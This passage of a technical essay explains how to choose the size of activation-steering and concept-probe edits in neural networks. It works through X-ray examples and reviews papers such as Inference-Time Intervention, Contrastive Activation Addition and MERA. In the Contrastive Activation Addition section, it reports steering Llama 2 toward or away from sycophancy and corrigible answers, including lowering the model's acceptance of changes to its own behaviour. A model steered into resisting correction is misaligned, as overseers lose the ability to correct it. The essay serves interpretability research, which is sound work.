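In the simplest setting, choosing λ is equivalent to choosing a target confidence. Suppose there is one concept, the wanted value is "present", the loss is cross-entropy (−ln p), and the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one. Moving perpendicular to w adds distance without reducing the loss, so the best edit runs along u. Its size t ≥ 0 minimises

F(t) = −λ ln p(t) + t,

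where p(t) is the probe probability at the score s + t‖w‖. When the score rises by one small unit, −ln p falls at a rate of 1 − p, and each unit of distance adds ‖w‖ to the score. The derivative is therefore

F'(t) = 1 − λ‖w‖(1 − p(t)).

The 1 is the cost of moving another unit, and λ‖w‖(1 − p) is the benefit, which shrinks as the probe becomes more confident. The two are equal at

p* = 1 − 1/(λ‖w‖).

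If an input is already at or above this probability, the drawbacks of moving it outweigh the benefits from the start, so it stays where it is. This is the GCAV rule with p* as the target.

With ‖w‖ = 5, λ = 0.2 gives a target of 0, so no input moves. At λ = 0.4, the edit stops at the boundary, and at λ = 3.2 it continues to a probability of 0.94. For λ between 0.2 and 0.4, the edit stops short of the boundary. At λ = 0.25, for instance, A's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.20 and the probe still classifies it as "absent".

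Squaring the distance breaks the equivalence. The cost of moving another unit is then 2t, and the edit stops where

2t = λ‖w‖(1 − p(t)).

The first small step now adds almost no penalty, so every input moves at least slightly, including those that already have the concept. Each further step adds a larger penalty, so an input that starts far from the boundary stops at a lower confidence than one that starts close to it. Solving the condition numerically for A and B gives the last two columns below.

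| λ | Target with plain distance | Edit to A, plain | Edit to B, plain | Final probability of A, squared | Final probability of B, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1.82 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.99 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2.14 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

At λ = 0.8, plain distance flips the probe for both X-rays, while squared distance flips it for A and leaves B classified as "absent". The paper by Laguna and colleagues specifies Euclidean distance and doesn't mention squaring it. Programmers often square distances for convenience, so anyone who reuses the paper's λ should also check whether the code squares the distance.

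These numbers are an illustration and do not reconstruct the experiments, which edited many concepts at once. With several concepts and plain distance, an edited state satisfies

‖Σₖ (cₖ − pₖ)wₖ‖ = 1/λ,

where cₖ is the wanted value of concept k, pₖ is its final probe probability and wₖ is its weight vector. (This assumes that the loss adds up over concepts. If it averages over K of them, the right-hand side is K/λ.) So λ fixes the size of a combined shortfall, and the confidence of any single concept can vary. For concepts that the user hasn't corrected, Laguna and colleagues set cₖ to the probe's original probability. The loss then penalises changes to those concepts, much as the constraints in GCAV do.

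The researchers tested λ values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2 on networks that they had not fine-tuned. They used a synthetic dataset of 50,000 examples, in which 30 yes–no concepts completely determined the correct label, and AwA2, which contains 37,322 photographs of 50 animal species described by 85 attributes. They replaced more and more of the predicted concepts with their true values and measured how well the network's final predictions separated the correct labels from the wrong ones. Larger values of λ made the corrections more effective on both datasets, and on AwA2 every λ tested helped.

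This is better evidence for overshooting than a probe's probability, because it concerns the final prediction. But the corrections were always true, so a stronger edit always gave the network more correct information. A doctor's mistaken correction would presumably do more harm at a large λ. The results also give little indication of an upper limit, since larger values worked better throughout the range. Other findings are less favourable. In plots of the synthetic data, raising λ moved many edited states outside the range of the originals, and the default of 0.8 didn't help chest X-ray networks without fine-tuning.

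### The same confidence at a different distance

The distance beyond the boundary needed to reach a target confidence p* is logit(p*)/‖w‖, so it depends on the length of w. Halving w and b leaves the boundary in place, as doubling them did earlier, but doubles this distance. The table compares three probes that differ only in scale.

| Weights w | Probability of A before the edit | Distance from A to the boundary | Edit to A for p* = 0.95 | Edit to C for p* = 0.99 |
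|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.69 | none |
| (3, 4) | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.99 | none |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.58 | 0.44 |

The three probes give the same yes-or-no answer for every X-ray, so they have the same accuracy. Yet A's edit is more than twice as long with the last probe as with the first. The scale also affects which inputs get an edit. C meets the 0.99 target with the first two probes but not with the third, which gives C a score of only 3.5.

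A stronger ridge penalty shortens w, which lengthens the edit needed to reach a given target. It usually changes the direction of w as well. Gao and colleagues choose the penalty that gives the highest accuracy on held-out examples. Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each example falls, so it doesn't measure how realistic the probe's probabilities are, even though those probabilities set the edit size. If two penalties tie on accuracy, the choice between them still affects how far the hidden states move.

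The data often can't determine the scale of w. Gao and colleagues checked 28 layers on each of six datasets and found a flat boundary that separated the training examples perfectly in 152 of the 168 cases. In such cases, only the penalty keeps w from growing without limit.

In Laguna and colleagues' objective, scale also changes the target itself, p* = 1 − 1/(λ‖w‖). At λ = 0.8 with plain distance, halving w lowers the target from 0.75 to 0.5 and shortens A's edit from 0.62 to 0.40. With a fixed target of 0.95, the same halving lengthens the edit from 0.99 to 1.58. Reusing a λ or p* from one experiment with another probe can therefore produce a very different edit.

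One remedy is to calibrate the probe, so that about 95% of the X-rays it gives a probability of 0.95 show a fracture. Temperature scaling does this by dividing all scores by a number T, chosen on held-out labelled examples. This is the same as dividing w and b by T, so the boundary stays in place and the distance beyond it needed to reach the chosen confidence is multiplied by T. If the example probe is overconfident and calibration gives T = 2, A's edit becomes 1.58.

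Calibration gives 0.95 a meaning that doesn't depend on the penalty, but it works less well for extreme targets. A probability of 0.9999 allows one exception in 10,000. Even if a researcher finds no exceptions among n examples, the true exception rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, so she would need about 30,000 examples with scores near the target to confirm a rate that low.

If the probe separates the held-out examples perfectly, the best-fitting T shrinks toward zero, and so does the distance beyond the boundary. A calibrated target of 0.95 then lies almost on the boundary, however far from it the real fractured X-rays are. Calibration also relies on frequencies from unedited X-rays, so the 95% doesn't carry over to A after its edit. A then has the score of an X-ray that probably shows a fracture, but the rest of its hidden state still comes from the original image.

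### Using the scores of real examples

If the purpose of overshooting is to land among real examples, one can read the target from their scores and leave probabilities out of it. This is close to what Koh and colleagues did with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores. For a probe, let s* be the chosen percentile. The edit is

t = (s* − s)/‖w‖.

Halving w and b also halves s*, s and ‖w‖, so t does not change. As long as the direction and the boundary stay the same, the distance does not depend on the length the ridge penalty gives w or on later calibration.

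Suppose a calibration set has five X-rays that show a fracture, with scores of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. Their median is 7, so A needs an edit of (7 + 2)/5 = 1.8, B needs an edit of 3.0, and C, already at 7, needs none. With the halved probe, the median is 3.5 and A's score is −1, so A's edit is again (3.5 + 1)/2.5 = 1.8. A's hidden state after the edit is therefore the same in both cases, but its probability is 0.999 under the original probe and 0.97 under the halved one.

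The result depends on which examples are used to compute the percentile. Koh and colleagues used all training examples, with and without the concept. This can fail when the concept is rare. If only 2% of X-rays show a fracture and the probe ranks them all at the top, the 95th-percentile score comes from an X-ray without a fracture, and it may even fall on the "absent" side of the boundary. Computing the percentile only over examples that have the concept avoids this.

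It is also safer to compute the percentiles on examples that the probe was not trained on. A probe with thousands of weights and few training examples can push the two groups' training scores far apart, and new examples will usually score less extremely. Edits based on training-set percentiles would then move the hidden state too far.

The researcher must still choose a percentile. The median gives the edited state a typical strength, while the 95th percentile matches some of the strongest cases. Koh and colleagues suspected that their choice of percentile partly explained why corrections worked less well in the versions that pass on raw scores. They left open how best to set those scores.

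## Adding the same shift to every input

The percentile rule still needs the probe's score for each input. A fixed shift needs only a direction u and one edit size t, and it adds t·u to every hidden state. In the X-ray example, a shift of 1 raises every score by ‖w‖ = 5.

| Input | Score before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| B | −8 | −3 | 0.05 |
| C | 7 | 12 | 0.99999 |

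The shift moves A across the boundary but not B. It also moves C a full unit unnecessarily, since the probe already classified C as "present". Even so, nearly all existing steering methods use a shift of fixed size, according to Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*.

### The case for one size

A fixed shift has one number to tune and does not depend on the probe's confidence in any single input. An error in the bias b or a poorly calibrated probability therefore does not affect it, though either would change the edits in the previous section.

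A fixed shift doesn't require a probe. The researcher can shift every hidden state by δ, the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. A minimal edit along δ would require choosing a threshold first, because δ has a direction and a length but doesn't define a boundary.

The shift also preserves the order of the inputs along the direction and the gaps between them, so B still scores lowest and C highest. A target confidence of 0.95 would instead give A and B the same score, and reflection would reverse the order. For a related reason, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses additive edits instead of clamping, which sets the concept to one value for every input. Clamping all three X-rays to a score of 3 would raise A and B but lower C, strengthening the concept in some inputs and weakening it in others.

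A constant edit also makes experiments easier to compare. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) uses one rule for the edit's direction, size and location across every model size and training stage, because settings fitted to each case would confound the comparison. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) uses a uniform shift as the control for edits whose size varies.

There is also a mathematical argument for moving every healthy X-ray's hidden state by the same shift. Suppose we want the average of these states to equal the average for fractured X-rays. The displacements must then average δ. Their mean squared length is ‖δ‖² plus the variance of the displacements, so it is smallest when every state moves by exactly δ. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) describes this result from *Representation Surgery*, which leaves states that already have the target concept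 unchanged. This is therefore an argument for moving A and B by the same amount, but not for moving C, because if C's group moves too, both averages shift by δ and the gap between them stays the same.

### Units for the size of a shift

Papers state the size of a shift in at least four units, so a "strength of 1" can mean quite different edits. Suppose that in a large set of X-rays, half of them with fractures, δ has length 2 and points along u. The hidden states have a standard deviation of 1.25 along u and an average norm of 2.5.

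| Unit | Length of one unit | Multiplier for an edit of t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit direction u | 1 | 1 |
| Raw mean difference δ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation along u | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| Average norm of the hidden states | 2.5 | 0.4 |

A multiplier times the length of its unit equals t. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) converts mean differences to norms using η = |α|m/r, where α is the multiplier, m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average norm at that layer. Here, a multiplier of 0.5 gives η = 0.5 × 2/2.5 = 0.4, so the edit is 40% as long as a typical hidden state.

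The size of a shift is simplest to state as a multiple of the unit direction, but the same multiple can be a large edit in one model and a small one in another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average norms of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model at the edited layers. An edit of size 10 is therefore 29% of the Llama norm but 0.6% of the Qwen norm. For this reason, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) objects to the convention of reporting raw sizes and uses a fraction of the norm instead.

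Adding the raw mean difference with a multiplier of 1 moves the average "absent" state to the average "present" one. But the length of this vector depends on how closely the differences for individual pairs of examples align. If two pairs differ by vectors of length 3 that are at right angles, the average of those vectors has length about 2.1. If the vectors are opposite, the average has length zero. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that the differences for individual pairs have similar lengths across datasets, while the averaged vectors differ widely in length because of this cancellation. A multiplier of 1 therefore makes a smaller edit for a concept whose pair differences are less aligned.

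Using the norm as the unit can make the edit much larger than using the difference between the group means. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), hidden states had average norms of 244 to 391 at the edited layers, while the mean differences had lengths of 33 to 59. One unit of norm would have been about seven times the mean difference, so the experiments used the mean difference as the unit.

There is still a reason to take the norm into account. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes on seven language models and found that rescaling every hidden state to length one barely affected the probes' performance, while probes given only the norm did little better than chance. The concepts therefore lay mainly in the direction of the hidden state, and the same shift changes that direction less when the state is longer. A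 shift of 1 at right angles to a state turns it by 22 degrees if its length is 2.5 and by 11 degrees if its length is 5.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) addresses this by shifting each hidden state by a fixed fraction of its norm, so t varies with the norm. At a fraction of 0.4, A would move by 0.89 and B by 1.65. B would reach a score of 0.25 and cross the boundary because its hidden state happens to have a large norm.

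### How two early methods chose their sizes

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make the language model LLaMA-7B answer more truthfully by editing the outputs of its attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information between tokens. They fitted a probe to each head and selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For every token the model generated, they shifted each selected head's output by 15 standard deviations along a "truthful" direction.

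They had no theoretical argument for 48 or 15, so they tried combinations on 81 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. As the shift grew, a score combining truthfulness and informativeness rose and then fell. The method raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

A shift of fifteen standard deviations is far more than most inputs need to cross a boundary that runs through the data. The probes on the edited heads would probably classify almost every shifted state as truthful, so it would hardly matter how far each input started from the boundary.

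Li and colleagues also compared directions in LLaMA-7B, tuning the size of the shift separately for each. The combined score was 30.5% without an edit, 34.8% with the probe's weights and 42.3% with the mean difference. This favours a method that doesn't require a boundary, though the mean-difference edit also changed the model's predictions on ordinary text more than the probe-weight edit did (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.27, against 0.06). Because the shift is constant, Li and colleagues could store it in the model's bias terms, so the edited model needed no extra computation.

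In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used multiples of the mean difference as the shift. They paired each multiple-choice question with two answer letters, one for a behaviour such as sycophancy and one for its opposite, and averaged the differences between the hidden states at the two letters. They then added a multiple of this average at every token after the user's prompt.

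To choose a layer, they tested every layer with multipliers of −1 and 1 and picked the one with the largest effect, which was layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. They then tried a range of multipliers at that layer. They kept the range limited because both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse at larger multipliers. Their printed example uses 2 and −2. They rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common length within each layer, but kept the differences in length between layers because hidden states grow through the network. As they acknowledge, the best multiplier size may differ between layers, so comparing all layers at the same size could have skewed the choice.

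In the 13-billion-parameter model, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer, such as accepting a change to the model's own behaviour, from 0.57 to 0.83. A multiplier of −1 lowered it to 0.45. For sycophancy, both multipliers lowered the probability from 0.63, to 0.60 with 1 and 0.56 with −1, so using the same multiplier for every input doesn't guarantee that the average moves in the intended direction.

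Panickssery and colleagues compared layers on the same held-out questions they used to measure the effects, which may make those effects look slightly too large. Raj tested the same method in four models, but chose the layer and multiplier on one set of data and measured the results on another. He chose only settings that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy in three general benchmarks. The size of the behavioural gains carried over well to the new data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But only 37.5% of the nonzero settings kept both a reliable gain and an acceptable loss when the limit was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was three.

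### The share of inputs a shift flips

An input on the "absent" side at distance D from the boundary flips once the shift t reaches D. The share of these inputs that flip is therefore the share with D ≤ t, which is the cumulative distribution of D at t.

Suppose the signed distances of the healthy X-rays in the large set above are normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.75. After a shift of t, the probe classifies a fraction Φ((t − 1)/0.75) of them as fractured, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

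| Shift t | Share of healthy X-rays classified as "present" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 99.6% |

The 9% at t = 0 are the probe's false alarms. The share rises fastest around t = 1, where most of the distances lie. The last few inputs need larger shifts, so reaching 99% requires moving every X-ray by 2.74, while the minimal edits for the same X-rays average 1.03.

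A shift large enough to move every input across the boundary overshoots most inputs by more if a few start very far from it. Gao and colleagues describe the edit sizes needed to reach their probe target as heavy-tailed, with occasional hard cases far above the median. Part of that spread comes from differences between layers, so a separate shift for each layer would overshoot less than one shift for the whole network.

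### Changing a model's decision to call a tool

Those shares describe the probe's answers. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) instead measured how often fixed shifts changed what a model did. They studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which write out their reasoning before deciding whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted the decision well. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random tool case above a random non-tool case, was over 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks.

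The edit added the mean difference between the tool and no-tool groups, computed at that same token, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. To suppress tool calls, the edit subtracted this difference instead. Each figure below comes from 100 held-out examples, with the model reasoning before answering.

| Model and benchmark | Multipliers | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
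|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

In one example, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool could only set the volume. The unedited model explained that it couldn't play the song. With a multiplier of 12, the model set the volume to 100.

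Adding δ once raises any state's score by w·δ, which is exactly the gap between the two groups' average scores. A multiplier of 4 (equivalent to t = 8 in the X-ray example) raises the score by four times that gap. That is enough to flip the probe's classification of almost any input, yet it changed at most 16% of the model's decisions. The curve of output flips therefore has to be measured from the model's behaviour, because distances to the probe boundary would predict far too many flips.

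Esakkiraja and colleagues used larger multipliers for GLM on BFCL because the hidden states there had a much larger average norm. Under Raj's formula, this explanation holds only if the mean difference did not grow in proportion to the norm. If both had tripled, a multiplier of 12 would still have produced a shift of the same size relative to the norm.

The size of the shift alone doesn't explain why decisions flipped. Shifts along an unrelated true-or-false direction changed none of the decisions, and for GLM on When2Call, tripling the shift hardly changed the share of suppressed calls.

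### Uneven needs and unreliable probes

The main objection to a fixed shift is that it edits some inputs too little and others too much, as it does with B and C. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that contrastive activation addition doesn't account for how much of a behaviour is already present, so the same multiplier can produce different final amounts. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) adds that inference-time intervention may make correct answers incorrect because it edits them too.

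Defenders of the fixed shift reply that the probe's errors change an edit sized by the probe but not a fixed shift. When the probe sets the size, noise that lowers B's score by 3 points makes B's edit 0.6 longer, and a healthy X-ray that the probe misclassifies as fractured gets no edit.

A fixed shift has a lower mean squared error than per-input sizing if the probe's errors vary more than the edit sizes the inputs require. Suppose an input requires an edit of size D to change the network's output as intended, and the probe estimates this size as D + e, where the errors e average zero and are unrelated to D. Per-input sizing then has a mean squared error of Var(e), and a fixed shift equal to the average of D has a mean squared error of Var(D).

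A compromise has a lower error than either. If D̄ is the average needed size and D̂ is the probe's estimate, the best rule of this linear form is

t = D̄ + k(D̂ − D̄), with k = Var(D)/(Var(D) + Var(e)).

When k = 0 this is a fixed shift, and when k = 1 it is full per-input sizing. With D̄ = 1 and k = 0.5, A's edit would be 0.7 and B's would be 1.3, compared with 0.4 and 1.6 at k = 1. The probe alone can't determine k, because it doesn't measure how large an edit the output needs.

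Experiments that hold the direction constant give mixed results. In *Steering When Necessary*, the full method beat a version that used the same strength for every input by 4 to 10 points on three TruthfulQA measures. The full method also skips answers it classifies as correct, so some of the gain may come from skipping those inputs rather than from adjusting the strength of the remaining edits.

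Hsu and colleagues compared a fixed shift size with the method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, which multiplies a common strength by a gate from a logistic probe. They averaged accuracy over 11 tasks and took directions from three sources, including the recursive feature machine, another kind of probe. Each cell gives the accuracy for the fixed size first, then for the gated size.

| Source of the direction | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
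|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 51.3 / 49.0 | 73.8 / 75.4 | 74.4 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 67.7 |
| Logistic probe | 55.1 / 50.4 | 74.3 / 75.3 | 76.3 / 76.3 | 66.3 / 64.6 |
| Mean difference | 46.8 / 48.1 | 75.9 / 73.8 | 74.6 / 73.7 | 69.0 / 67.7 |

The gate won five of the twelve comparisons, lost six and tied one. Hsu and colleagues point out that the gate's probe learns to detect when an input needs steering, not how large an edit will work. Their test also made little use of the gate's main advantage, because the prompts did not ask for the wanted behaviour, so most needed an edit. The fixed shift would do worse on a test with more inputs like C.

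How much varying the size helps also depends on the task. Hsu and colleagues' own method learns context-dependent sizes from example completions. Compared with a fixed size, it gained 34 points on step-by-step reasoning and 1.5 on positive sentiment, but lost almost 5 on ornate vocabulary.

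## Setting the size from the model's outputs

A researcher can find how large an edit the network's output needs by running the remaining layers. The probe can't measure this. She keeps the probe's direction, tries several edit sizes on a calibration set (labelled examples not used to train the probe) and compares the network's final predictions.

Choosing the size by testing the model's outputs takes far less data than choosing the direction the same way. Testing even one candidate direction means running the network on many examples, and a direction in Gemma 2-2B has 2,304 entries. The size along a given direction is a single number, and ten or twenty values may cover the useful range. Sizes tested directly also don't depend on the length of w, whereas sizes set by a target confidence do.

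The researcher still has to decide which output to measure. Suppose an X-ray network gives fractures too little weight in its diagnoses. If a doctor picks the edit size that makes the diagnoses most accurate, the edit may be larger than a real fracture would justify, because the excess compensates for the underweighting. The larger edit is useful if she wants correct diagnoses, but misleading if she wants to know what the network would have predicted had it detected the fracture.

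### A threshold on predicted error

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, developed MERA, a method that edits a language model's hidden states to make its answers more accurate. The concept their probes predict is the model's own error. For a question with a fixed list of possible answers, they define the error as one minus the probability the model gives to the correct answer. At each layer, they fit a linear regression with no bias term or sigmoid to predict this error from the hidden state, so the predicted error is s = w·h.

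They then choose a threshold α and look for the shortest displacement v that brings the predicted error down to it:

minimise ‖v‖² subject to w·(h + v) ≤ α.

The solution is

- v = 0 if w·h ≤ α,
- v = ((α − w·h)/‖w‖²)w if w·h > α.

This is the target-confidence formula with a predicted error, α, in place of logit(p*). The edit size is t = min(0, (α − s)/‖w‖), which is never positive because the state moves only against w, toward lower error.

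For example, let w = (0.3, 0.4), so ‖w‖ = 0.5, and let α = 0.3. The hidden state (0, 2) has a predicted error of 0.8. Its edit is (−0.5/0.25)(0.3, 0.4) = (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The edited state is (−0.6, 1.2), and its predicted error is 0.3. A state with a predicted error of 0.5 moves 0.4, and one with a predicted error of 0.2 does not move.

The paper also mistakenly gives the solution as v = λw with λ = max(0, (α − w·h)/‖w‖²). When the predicted error is above α, the fraction is negative and λ is zero, so the state that needs an edit gets none. When the predicted error is below α, the fraction is positive and the edit raises it to α. In the example, the state at 0.8 would not move and the state at 0.2 would move up to 0.3. Replacing max with min gives the correct rule.

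Hedström and colleagues apply the rule at every layer and to every token. They trained each probe only at the token where the model gives its answer, but in a check on four combinations of model and dataset, the probes predicted about as well at other tokens.

An edited state has a predicted error of exactly α at its own layer, but the model's actual error may fall by more, by less or not at all. The researchers therefore choose α by its effect on accuracy. For each of ten values between 0 and 1, they run the edited model on 210 or 250 calibration questions and measure the change in accuracy from the unedited model. They keep the value with the largest gain among those that pass a statistical test. If none passes, they leave the model unedited for that task. Each task has at most one α, and the probe determines how the edit varies from input to input.

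### How large a gain the test requires

A threshold passes if its gain in accuracy on the calibration set exceeds ε + b, where

b = √(ln(2K/δ)/(2N)).

K is the number of thresholds, N is the number of calibration questions, δ is the accepted risk of approving a useless edit, and ε is the smallest gain worth having, which Hedström and colleagues set to zero. With K = 10, δ = 0.01 and N = 250,

b = √(ln 2000/500) = √(7.60/500) = 0.123.

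The edited model must therefore gain more than 12.3 percentage points, or at least 31 more correct answers out of 250. With 210 questions, the threshold is 13.5 points. For a gain of five points to pass, the calibration set would need about 1,520 questions.

Trying more sizes raises the requirement only a little, because K appears only inside the logarithm. With 1,000 thresholds instead of ten, the requirement would rise from 12.3 to 15.6 points. The paper suggests a less conservative alternative, which is to choose α on one part of the calibration set and test it on the rest. With an even split and the same type of bound, the requirement is 14.6 points, because halving N raises it more than reducing K to 1 lowers it. An even split lowers the requirement only when K exceeds 2/δ, which is 200 here.

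The formula for b comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N independent values is likely to fall from its expected value. The limit is proportional to the range of the values. The proof in the paper assumes a range from 0 to 1, which is right for accuracy because each answer scores 0 or 1. But the test uses the difference in accuracy, which for a single question is 1 if the edit corrects the answer, −1 if it makes a correct answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. This range is 2, so the required gain doubles to 24.7 points. At 12.3 points, the inequality only limits the risk of a false approval to exp(−Nb²/2) = 0.15 per threshold. Over ten thresholds these limits add up to 1.5, and since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway, the inequality gives no guarantee for the whole test.

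The printed test may still work well, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case and an edit usually leaves many answers unchanged. Suppose an edit changes whether the answer is correct for a share q of questions, and helps as often as it hurts. The measured gain then has a standard deviation of √(q/N). At q = 0.4 this is 4 points, so a useless edit would show a gain of 12.3 points about once in 1,000 attempts, or once in 100 over ten thresholds, which is the intended risk. If the edit affected every question, the risk would be about 2.6% per threshold and up to 26% over ten. McNemar's test would account for q, because it compares the number of answers corrected with the number made wrong.

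### What MERA gained

Hedström and colleagues tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with one to three billion parameters, each with and without instruction training. The tasks were yes-or-no questions about financial headlines, spam detection in text messages, sentiment classification of financial texts, and high-school and professional questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. A positive score is the share of the gap to perfect accuracy that the method closed, and a negative score is the share of correct answers that it lost. In each cell, the first number is the score for the model's prediction at the end of the prompt, and the second is the score for the first valid answer in its generated text.

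| Dataset | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama, instruct | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma, instruct | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.52 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0 | 0.42 / 0 | 0.15 / 0 | 0.47 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0 |
| Spam | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0 / 0.41 | 0 / 0.12 | 0 / 0 | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.87 / 0 |
| Sentiment | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.49 / 0.33 | 0.16 / 0.21 | 0 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.41 |
| MMLU, high school | 0 / 0 | 0.33 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | −0.01 / −0.01 |
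| MMLU, professional | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.10 / 0.10 |

MERA raised accuracy in 24 of the 60 cases and lowered it slightly in two. Accuracy did not change in the other 34, presumably because no threshold passed the test and the model ran unedited. On the MMLU questions, it did not change in 19 of 24 cases.

The method avoids much of the harm that fixed edits cause. One fixed edit added, at a set strength, the mean difference between the 100 training questions with the highest errors and the 100 with the lowest. It lowered accuracy in 25 of the 60 cases. Sizing edits along the same direction with MERA's rule raised accuracy in 15 cases, left it unchanged in 45 and lowered it in none. The comparison isn't exact, since the fixed edit changed one layer and MERA changed all of them. A fixed edit along the weights of a logistic probe gave the most erratic results. In Llama-3.2-1B,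 it scored 0.88 on spam by the first way of taking answers and −1.00 by the second.

The largest gains may come from simply changing the models' default answer. In the yes-or-no dataset, 67.5% of the correct answers are "no". The scores in the table and the models' unedited accuracy imply that MERA brought all six models to between 66% and 70% by the first way of taking answers, about what a model would get by always answering "no". The unedited Qwen instruct model scored 32.8%, about what it would get by always answering "yes". On spam, the three highest first scores imply accuracies of 88% to 89%, while the more common label makes up 86% of the dataset. Always giving the same answer can't explain some other gains. Qwen instruct rose from 7% to 72% on sentiment, where the most common label accounts for 55%, and Llama instruct rose from 20% to 46% on high-school MMLU, where the most common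 answer accounts for 31%. Hedström and colleagues leave open whether calibrating on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, would produce more balanced edits than calibrating on accuracy.

One result conflicts with the test as printed. Gemma instruct already answered 90% of the sentiment questions correctly, so it could not have gained 12 points unless the calibration questions were harder. MERA should have left that model unchanged, but the reported score is 0.16. The paper's table of raw accuracy changes is also inconsistent with some of the scores. For Gemma-2-2B on yes-or-no questions, the table shows a four-point loss, but the score is zero.

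The evaluation measured accuracy on the task each edit was calibrated for. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that MERA may impair general capabilities, such as reasoning or text generation on unrelated tasks. The calibration test can't detect such damage, because an edit passes if it raises accuracy enough on the chosen questions.

### Limiting the change in the next token

A researcher without labels can still use the outputs to set an upper limit. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim proposed adjusting the strength of an edit by the change it causes in the model's next-token probabilities. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, adapted a simplified version. They run the model without an edit and with each of several candidate sizes, and choose

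t* = the largest t for which D(P‖Pₜ) ≤ ε.

P is the next-token distribution without the edit, Pₜ is the distribution with it, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and ε is now the permitted divergence.

The divergence includes the intended change as well as the side effects, so the limit can block the very output flip that the researcher wants. Suppose a model chooses between two words and gives the wrong one a probability of p. To flip the choice, an edit must bring the two probabilities at least to 0.5 each, which takes a divergence of

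p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9 this is 0.37, and for p = 0.99 it is 0.64. A limit of 0.5 would allow an edit to correct the first mistake but not the second, so the model's most confident mistakes are the ones that remain. For a two-word choice, a limit above ln 2 = 0.69 never prevents a flip. (Other limits depend on how far the edited hidden state departs from the usual distribution of activations, which a later section examines.)

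Zhao and colleagues used the method in language-model agents that do household tasks, shop online, run school science experiments and move through a grid world, all in simulation. They took the direction from the agent's successful and failed attempts at similar tasks. Average scores rose from 22.6 to 28.9 in MiniCPM3-4B, from 28.1 to 31.4 in Qwen3-4B and from 30.6 to 36.3 in Qwen3-8B. Contrastive activation addition, which used one direction for a whole dataset, lowered the scores by 4 to 11 points. The two methods differ in direction as well as size, so the results don't show how much the divergence limit contributed.

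Testing the candidate sizes took 130 milliseconds, about twice the 63 milliseconds the unedited model needed to process its prompt. After that, the edit added no measurable delay. According to Hsu and colleagues, the original method instead recomputes the strength for each token from the divergence itself, so it needs two passes through the model per token.

### Searching for a chosen behaviour

When the desired behaviour can be measured on a scale, a researcher can search for the edit size that produces a particular value. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in economic games, in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. In the lottery game, the model chooses between a guaranteed 50 tokens of play money and an even chance of n tokens or nothing. The switching point is the value of n at which the model takes the gamble half the time.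 A risk-neutral player would switch at 100, and the unedited model switched at about 125.

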